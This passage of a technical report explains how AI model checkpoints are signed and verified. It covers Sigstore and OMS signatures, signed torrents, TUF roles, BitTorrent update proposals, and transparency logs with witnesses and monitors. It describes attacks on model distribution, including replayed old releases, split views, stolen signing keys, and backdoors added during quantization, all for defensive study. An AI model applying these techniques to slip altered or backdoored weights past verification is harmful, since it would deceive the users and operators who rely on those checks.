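Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists Cohere as another adopter, but gives no count of signed models.

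Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, has tried to make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle account, verifies the signature and displays the result. Maruseac said in July 2026 that Kaggle's upload software was creating signatures and its servers were checking them.

OpenSSF says that users of such a system no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. They still have to check the account name, because the `Open-OSS` account that imitated OpenAI would have received a valid signature for its own uploads. Kaggle also acts as the login service in this design, so an intruder who controlled its systems could sign an altered model in any user's name.

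Fewer systems check signatures by default. Maruseac described automatic checking in PyTorch and similar software as a future possibility, and said that tools like Ollama still needed to add it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that companies still had to set up the check themselves when their servers downloaded models.

### A complete check of the 140 GB file

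An OMS signature on a finished checkpoint, like Bitcoin Core's signed list, lets the user check a file only after downloading it. A publisher can avoid this drawback by signing the .torrent file too. The OMS software treats a model as a folder of files, so it can sign a folder that contains only a torrent.

Suppose a laboratory releases the 140 GB example file as a version 2 torrent with 16 MiB pieces. It signs the torrent through Sigstore with the Google account `models@lab.example`. A user learned the account's name from the laboratory's documentation months ago, and now gets the torrent and its signature from an unknown mirror. The check has seven steps:

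| Step | What the user or software compares | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate | Its issuer with Sigstore, and its account and login service with the expected ones | The signing key belonged to someone logged in to the laboratory's account |
| 2. Signature | The signature with the statement, using the key in the certificate | The key's holder approved the statement |
| 3. Descriptor | The torrent's SHA-256 digest with the one in the statement | This is the torrent the key's holder approved, including its tracker and web seed addresses |
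| 4. Name | The model name and version in the torrent with the ones the user wants | The torrent is labelled as the right model and version |
| 5. Piece digests | The root computed from the 8,345 piece digests with the root in the info dictionary | The piece digests describe the approved file |
| 6. Pieces | Each piece, on arrival, with its digest | The downloaded data is the approved file |
| 7. Loading | The pieces on disk with the same digests | The file has not changed since the download |

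The first five steps need less than 300 kB of data, so the user can reject a false torrent before the main download begins. If the mirror replaced only the torrent, step 3 would fail. If it also signed the false torrent with its own Google account, steps 2 and 3 would succeed but step 1 would fail, because the certificate would contain the wrong account. A false piece from a peer would fail at step 6.

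Checking pieces as they arrive also saves time. In Kliukovkin's test, a 140 GB download took 37 minutes without hashing. Hashing the data during the download didn't measurably change that time, but a separate check afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes. The test machine's disk handled only 125 MiB per second, so just reading the file again would take about 18 minutes. A faster disk would make the separate check much shorter.

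### Knowing whose signature to expect

A valid signature is useful only if the user knows whose it should be, and Sigstore's software has no default expected signer. CoSAI recommends that users decide which identities they trust before checking any signatures.

IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and tells users to expect the account `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's own login service. The address has capital letters in the command but not in the text, so software that compares the names exactly would accept only one spelling. A bigger problem is that an imitator could publish equally clear instructions with a different address.

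A company can deal with this by having someone confirm each publisher's account once and add it to a list that its software checks on every download. The list should also specify the model, because otherwise, as Kliukovkin points out, an attacker could substitute a different model signed by the same publisher.

### Getting the first key

Signatures still require a trusted channel, since the user has to get the publisher's key or account name from somewhere. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC. This has the same weakness as LibreAGI's key, because an intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three.

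A user who saved the certificate the first time could detect a later substitution. The user could also compare the certificate with a copy from another source, and would need to do so only once for all of NVIDIA's models.

Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a preview of its own version of the software, uses a similar approach for private Sigstore services. The user installs a root file once, and the software then handles key changes automatically. But in Red Hat's example, the root file comes from the same server as the later updates, so the user should confirm it some other way.

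With the public Sigstore service, the root keys come with the software, so the user first needs a genuine copy of it. NVIDIA recommends checking the software's SHA-256 digest during installation. The expected digest also has to come from a trusted source, but a company can verify the software once and distribute it to all its machines.

### Users who skip the check

Many people won't run an extra command after a long download, so Maruseac proposes that hubs verify signatures during upload and that loading software verify them again before use. Users who trust the hub could rely on its label, while others could run the check themselves.

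Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into KServe, a system that companies use to run models on clusters of servers. In the strict mode, a model doesn't start if its signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking software crashes. Rejecting unsigned models is essential because an attacker who controls the storage can delete signatures. Another mode only warns. Kliukovkin intends it as a temporary step and says it gives no guarantee of integrity. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

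A rule requiring signatures is hard to apply to public models in general because most are unsigned. It is more practical to require signatures only from publishers known to sign everything, such as IBM for Granite 4.0.

Automatic checks also have to report failures correctly. In version 1.0 of the OMS software, the command-line tool could display a success message and return the exit code for success after verification had failed. A script that relied on that exit code would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the error.

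### Converted copies

The most serious objection is that many people run quantized copies, which have been converted to store the weights with fewer bits, and the developer's signature doesn't match them. CoSAI says whoever converts a model should sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this signature identifies the converter but doesn't show that the conversion was honest. A converter could add a backdoor and still sign the file.

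Sharif has drafted an internet standard that includes a signed record for quantized models. OpenSSF plans a similar record for version 2 of its format, which would put all signed claims about a model into one file, including the claim that one model is a quantized copy of another. Such a record would help users trace a file to its source, but they would still have to trust the converter's claim.

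Repeating the conversion and getting exactly the same file would be stronger evidence. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the compiler and processor used.

Many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories, and the published descriptions were enough for only one. Two missing details explained most of the failures:

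- **The format of each tensor.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mixture of number formats, but the converter had chosen different formats for some tensors. The file's header lists the actual choices.
- **The compiler's treatment of arithmetic.** Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change the stored weights.

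With both details, seven of the eight files came out identical on Intel-type processors and five on Arm processors. In a separate test of four formats, turning off the merged arithmetic removed the differences between the two platforms. In the one model tested for quality, this raised the error measure by a negligible 0.06%.

Some conversions also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed a matrix from the same text, it differed slightly from the original, and 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted model changed. Converters therefore need to publish the matrix they used and include its digest in a signed record.

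A few independent groups could recreate popular files and sign the digests that matched, so that not every user would have to repeat the work. Volunteers already rebuild the Debian operating system's packages in much the same way, and more than 96% of those packages come out identical in Debian's tests. A match would show that the converter had followed the stated procedure, but it wouldn't catch the attack in *Mind the Gap*, which works through an honest conversion.

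Until such records exist, a user who wants to rely on the developer's signature can download the signed original and convert it themselves. For the example model, that means downloading 140 GB to make a four-bit file of about 40 GB.

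## Old versions, split views and stolen keys

A signature on a faulty release stays valid after the publisher replaces that release. It also doesn't show whether other users received the same descriptor, or whether someone else has obtained the publisher's key. An attacker can exploit any of these gaps and still pass the signature check.

### Attacks that a valid signature permits

Suppose a laboratory signs version 1.0 of a model in January. In March it discovers that a Python file in the checkpoint lets anyone who can send the model a prompt run commands on the server, so it signs a corrected version 1.1. The attacks then work as follows:

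- In a replay attack, a mirror sends version 1.0, with its genuine signature, to a company that installs the model for the first time in April. The attacker can then take over the company's server through the known flaw.
- In a freeze attack, the company already has version 1.0 and regularly asks for updates. The mirror keeps sending January's list of releases, so the company believes that 1.0 is current.
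- A mix-and-match attack combines files that never belonged together. If the laboratory also releases a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a mirror could supply the new model with an old filter that doesn't recognise its output format.
- A split view requires someone who can sign as the laboratory, such as a dishonest employee. This person signs two descriptors for version 1.1 and sends the altered one only to a chosen customer.
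- A thief with the laboratory's key can sign an entirely false version 1.2 and offer it to everyone.

A single signed manifest prevents mixing within a checkpoint, but it doesn't help with parts that the publisher signs separately, like the filter.

### A mirror run by an invented company

Researchers studied these attacks on package managers, the programs that install and update software, long before people downloaded models from mirrors. In *A Look In the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten package managers and tested how easily an attacker could become an official mirror.

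The researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and an administrator named Jeremy Martin, and rented a server for $200 a month. They offered it as a mirror to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu, and all five Linux distributions added it to their official lists. Military and government computers were among those that contacted the mirror, which served only genuine, current files.

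A mirror's operator has no signing key, but can keep old signed files and choose who receives them. Fedora let operators claim a range of internet addresses and directed users in that range to their mirror. Some distributions checked automatically that their mirrors were up to date, but an operator could recognise the checking computer by its address and send it current files. The operator of a model mirror could likewise send version 1.1 to the laboratory and 1.0 to a targeted company.

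To estimate the damage, the researchers took 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions. The result depended on what the package manager would accept:

| What a mirror could send | Estimated computers compromised in 13 days |
|---|---|
| Its own packages, or a vulnerable package alongside any other | Roughly 3,500 |
| Old signed packages from different dates | About 900 |
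| Old signed packages, but only as a complete set from one date | Under 500 |
| Only current packages | None |

YUM, the package manager CentOS used, belongs in the top row. It checked a signature on every package but didn't check the separate list of each package's dependencies, so a mirror could add a vulnerable package to any installation.

Cappos and colleagues concluded that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 computers a week. These figures are rough. The estimates for replayed packages are upper limits, because the request log didn't show whether a computer was installing a package or updating one, and most package managers refuse to replace a package with an older version. The estimates may also be too low, because the researchers picked the vulnerable versions at random, while a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages. The order of the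 rows is more reliable, because each row leaves the attacker fewer choices than the one above.

Several distributions confirmed the problems and started fixing them. A few months later, Samuel and Cappos (2009) reported in *package managers still vulnerable* that some of the most popular package managers still did not fully protect their users.

### The Update Framework

Work on a general solution, The Update Framework (TUF), began in late 2009 and built on this research. TUF divides the authority to sign among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

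- The root file lists the keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. The publisher keeps the root keys offline.
- The targets file lists the names, sizes and digests of the files that users can install. This role can delegate part of its authority, for example by letting one team sign only speech models.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of every targets file, including those of delegated teams.
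- The timestamp file gives the version number of the current snapshot, and normally its digest. An automated system signs it again at short intervals, so its key has to stay online.

Every file has a version number and an expiry date. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp is separate from the snapshot partly because programs download the timestamp so often and partly so that the snapshot key can stay offline.

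Suppose the laboratory distributes its .torrent files through TUF and signs a new timestamp every day, valid for two days. A user's program last checked for updates on 1 March, when it stored root version 3, timestamp 60, snapshot 12 and targets 8. The laboratory releases model 1.1 on 10 March, and the program checks again that day:

| File the program receives | What it checks | Attack it stops |
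|---|---|---|
| Root | Looks for version 4, finds none, and checks that version 3 has not expired | An attacker adding their own keys |
| Timestamp 69 | The signature, a number higher than 60, and the expiry date | Replay and freeze |
| Snapshot 13 | The signature, expiry date, and match with timestamp 69; no targets file may have a lower number than before or disappear | Mix-and-match, and replay of a single team's files |
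| Targets 9 | The required number of signatures, the expiry date, and the version number in snapshot 13 | A false list of models |
| Torrent for model 1.1 | The name, size and digest in targets 9 | The wrong model, or a download that never ends |

The program can then download the 140 GB model and check its pieces in the usual way.

If the mirror sent files from 20 February instead, the program would reject timestamp 51 because it had already seen 60. If the mirror sent the files from 1 March again, the version numbers would pass, but the program would reject the files because timestamp 60 expired on 3 March. A new user has no stored timestamp to compare, so a mirror could give that user an old list, but only if its timestamp is less than two days old.

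Under the specification, a program should stop without an error if the new timestamp has the same version number as the stored one. This step comes before the expiry check, so a program that followed the steps literally would miss the simplest freeze attack, in which the mirror keeps sending the same timestamp. A program therefore also has to check the stored timestamp's expiry date.

TUF detects a freeze but can't force a hostile mirror to deliver the update. The user has to find another source.

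The constant signing is also a burden. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF", since it addresses a fairly narrow threat. If an AI laboratory closes, its last timestamp soon expires, and the software reports an error for a model that hasn't changed. Archives that preserve old models need a way to check a saved digest without a current timestamp.

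### Recovering from a stolen key

With an ordinary signing key, a single theft is enough to deceive every user. TUF limits what each key can do:

| Keys the thief has | What the thief can do | How the publisher recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new releases by continuing to sign the current snapshot | The root role replaces the timestamp key |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine different teams' files from different dates | The root role replaces both keys |
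| Timestamp, snapshot and enough targets keys | Offer a false model | The root role replaces the keys, and the publisher signs a list without the false model |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys | Users need a new root file through another channel |

To replace root keys, the publisher signs the new root file with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A user who has been offline for years downloads every intermediate version in order and checks each against the one before. This fails if the publisher has lost too many old keys to sign the next version.

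A thief can also sign very high version numbers, which The Update Framework's *Security* calls a fast-forward attack. If the thief signs timestamp version 1,000,000, users' programs will reject the laboratory's genuine version 70 as old. TUF programs therefore delete their stored timestamp and snapshot when the root role replaces the key for either one, so that they can accept lower version numbers again.

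Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* gives an example with five root keys, any two of which can sign. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least two being stolen would be 2.3%. That is only about half the risk for a single key, because there are five people to attack. Requiring three signatures would reduce the risk to 0.12%, and the publisher could still sign after losing two keys. These figures are too low if the holders share an office network or password manager.

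The same service uses one online key for the other three roles. This is convenient, but whoever steals that key can offer false files until the root holders replace it. TUF's specification forbids online keys for any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install.

### BitTorrent's own update mechanisms

An ordinary infohash always refers to the same data, so BitTorrent needs another way to tell users about a new version. In the older proposal, *Updating Torrents Via Feed URL* (BEP 39; Norberg and Brown, 2012), the publisher puts a web address in the info dictionary, and the user's program regularly sends the torrent's infohash to that address. If the server replies with a new torrent, the program downloads its data. It may do this without asking the user only if the new torrent has a signature that matches a certificate in the old one.

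The signature prevents a mirror from forging an update, but BEP 39 has no version numbers or expiry dates. Whoever controls the web address can offer version 1.0 as an update to version 1.1, withhold every update, or send different signed torrents to different users. A thief who steals the signing key can redirect all of a program's later update requests to their own server by signing one false torrent, because once the program accepts a new torrent, it checks that torrent's address instead of the old one.

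*Updating Torrents Via DHT Mutable Items* (BEP 46; Matteis, 2016) replaces the web server with the peers' distributed hash table. Users start from a magnet link that contains the publisher's public key. The publisher signs a short record with the current infohash and a sequence number, and stores it in that table under a hash of the key. To release a new version, the publisher signs a record with a higher number.

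libtorrent's *BitTorrent extension for arbitrary DHT store* describes the underlying rules. A computer that stores a record must check the signature and reject any record whose number is lower than the one it has. This stops a replay as long as the user reaches at least one honest computer with the current record and chooses the highest number. An attacker who controls all the computers that answer the user can still return an old record. The rules don't require the user's program to remember the highest number it has seen, though a careful program would.

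Records may disappear after two hours unless someone announces them again, but this doesn't prevent a freeze, because anyone can announce an old record again without the private key and the record contains no signed expiry date.

Neither mechanism lets an attacker mix files within a torrent, because the infohash covers them all. But BEP 46 doesn't prevent a split view. Someone with the key can sign two records with the same sequence number and store them on different computers. Each computer will keep the record it received first.

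BEP 46 also has no way to replace a stolen key, because the key is part of the link. A thief could sign a false infohash with the highest permitted sequence number, 2^63 − 1, and the publisher could never sign a higher one. The publisher would have to persuade every user to switch to a new link.

Both proposals are still drafts. In *Ask HN*, Hacker News user absurdistan reported finding no mention of BEP 46 in the documentation of major BitTorrent programs. A publisher who wants automatic updates today would do better to distribute .torrent files through TUF.

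### Public logs of signatures

TUF stops mirrors from presenting false versions, but someone with enough of the publisher's keys can still sign one list for the public and another for a chosen victim. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public record to which its operator can only add entries, and users' software rejects any signature that isn't in it.

Sigstore's log, Rekor, records each signature along with the digest of the signed data and the certificate or public key. It does not store the model. Rekor arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs its root, which allows two kinds of proof.

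An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. It is checked like a single BitTorrent block, with the entry as the leaf. For a log of a billion entries, the proof is about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. Rekor returns the proof when the publisher submits the signature, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises publishers to store the proof with the signed file so that users don't have to fetch it from the log.

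A consistency proof shows that the log has grown without changing its earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries and the root R4, and now has six. In simplified form, the new root is:

R6 = H(R4 + H(L4 + L5))

Here L4 and L5 are the digests of the two new entries. Someone who saved R4 needs only one more digest, H(L4 + L5), to compute R6 and compare it with the log's signed root. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, the two roots would differ unless the operator had found a SHA-256 collision.

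### Witnesses against split views

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing the laboratory one with only its genuine signatures and the victim another with a false signature added. Inclusion proofs would work in both, and each log would remain consistent as it grew.

Outside computers called witnesses make this difficult. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed a root of the public log therefore won't sign a root of a conflicting log. The victim's software can require signatures from several witnesses.

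The number of witness signatures required determines how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get conflicting logs accepted. If five of 15 witnesses must sign, the operator could show different logs to three groups of honest witnesses and get enough signatures for each. If eight must sign, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, who would have to sign both versions. If 11 must sign, they share at least seven, so the attack needs at least seven dishonest witnesses.

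Google's TrustFabric team has placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with custodians around the world. transparency.dev considers them all reliant on one organisation's reputation and wants more independent operators. A fault or dishonest change in the shared design could affect all 15, which would invalidate the arithmetic above.

Witnesses for Rekor are a recent addition. When Sigstore released Rekor v2 in 2025, it said witnessing would follow soon. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists witnessing as part of the design. On transparency.dev, TrustFabric says it is still preparing its production witness.

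Users can also require entries in several separate logs, but their software has to count the logs correctly. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, Sigstore's library for the Go programming language counted entries instead of log operators, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. Version 1.2.0 fixed the error.

### Someone has to watch the log

Suppose a thief takes over the laboratory's account, `models@lab.example`, and signs a false version 1.2. The thief must enter the signature in Rekor, or users' software will reject it. Rekor accepts the entry, the witnesses confirm that the log has grown correctly, and every check on the user's machine succeeds.

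Nothing in the entry shows that the model is false. Only the laboratory knows that it didn't release a version 1.2, so it has to check the log itself. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) says that having entries in a log "doesn't mean that they're trustworthy by default".

The security company Trail of Bits has prepared a program called rekor-monitor for general use. It checks that the log remains consistent and reports new entries under a chosen account name. If the laboratory ran rekor-monitor every hour, it could learn of the false signature by three in the morning. The alert should go to a different account, since the thief could delete a message sent to `models@lab.example`.

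Publishers can run the monitor through GitHub, but a service that would send alerts to subscribers was still a proposal in December 2025. Rekor v2 removed the old search index, so publishers can't periodically search for their own names instead. Sigstore plans to replace the index.

Monitoring works only if users' software checks that the log entry matches the file. Until January 2026, Sigstore's signing tool Cosign could accept an entry unrelated to the file. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that a thief could attach any existing entry to a false signature, and the key's owner would have found no trace of that signature in the log. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

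Even after the laboratory detects the theft and recovers its account, the false signature still passes verification, because the certificate was valid when the thief used it. The laboratory has to publish the false model's digest so that users can block it. With TUF, the laboratory could sign a new list without the model, and users' programs would stop offering the model at their next update. Machines that had already loaded it would still need cleaning.

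### Logs for AI models

When Sigstore launched model signing in 2025, it recommended that every training system sign its models this way. The log was meant to help companies notice if a rogue employee released a model in their name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also presents the log as a public record for checking a model's signature. But the signing software makes a log entry only if the publisher signs through Sigstore, not if the publisher uses a plain key or its own certificate.

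*Atlas* (2025) proposes logging the steps that produced a model as well as the finished files. Software inside the training system would sign records of changes to the data, settings and weights, and a verification service would compare these records with known good values in the log. A user could then detect that a model's weights had changed after the last recorded training step, even if the publisher had signed the changed weights.

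A log can also make it riskier for a dishonest publisher to give testers one version of a model and customers another. The publisher would have to log two different digests for the same release, and anyone who compared them could ask why. The log doesn't help if everyone receives the same backdoored model.

### Before signing and after checking

If an intruder alters the weights before the laboratory signs them, the laboratory will sign the altered model, and its monitor will find only the expected entry. Google (2025) acknowledges this in its announcement of model signing, where it promises a trustworthy model only if the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised".

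Evidence from training is hard to recover later. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers can in principle recreate the build record of ordinary software by rebuilding it, but that training varies randomly, so its original record is the only authoritative one. A laboratory can at least hash each shard as the training machines write it and have a separate machine compare the digests before signing. This would catch changes made in storage but not changes made during training.

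*Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to verify the training as well, using a compact summary of the weights to check that each step followed from the last. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, this method detected every kind of tampering that noticeably changed the model's output. In single-GPU tests on models with around a billion parameters, checking 1% of steps reduced the GPU's efficiency by less than 3%. Kimi K3 has about 2,800 times as many parameters as those larger models and needs many GPUs working together, so the loss of efficiency at that scale is still uncertain.

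An attacker who controls the user's machine can replace the verification software with a program that always reports success. Setting back the machine's clock would make an expired TUF timestamp look current.

A company can reduce this risk by checking each new model on two separately managed machines, using verification programs written by different developers. A flaw like the one in Cosign would then have to exist in both programs to go unnoticed. The servers that run the model still have to check what they load, but an intruder on one of them could skip that check or change the weights in memory afterwards.
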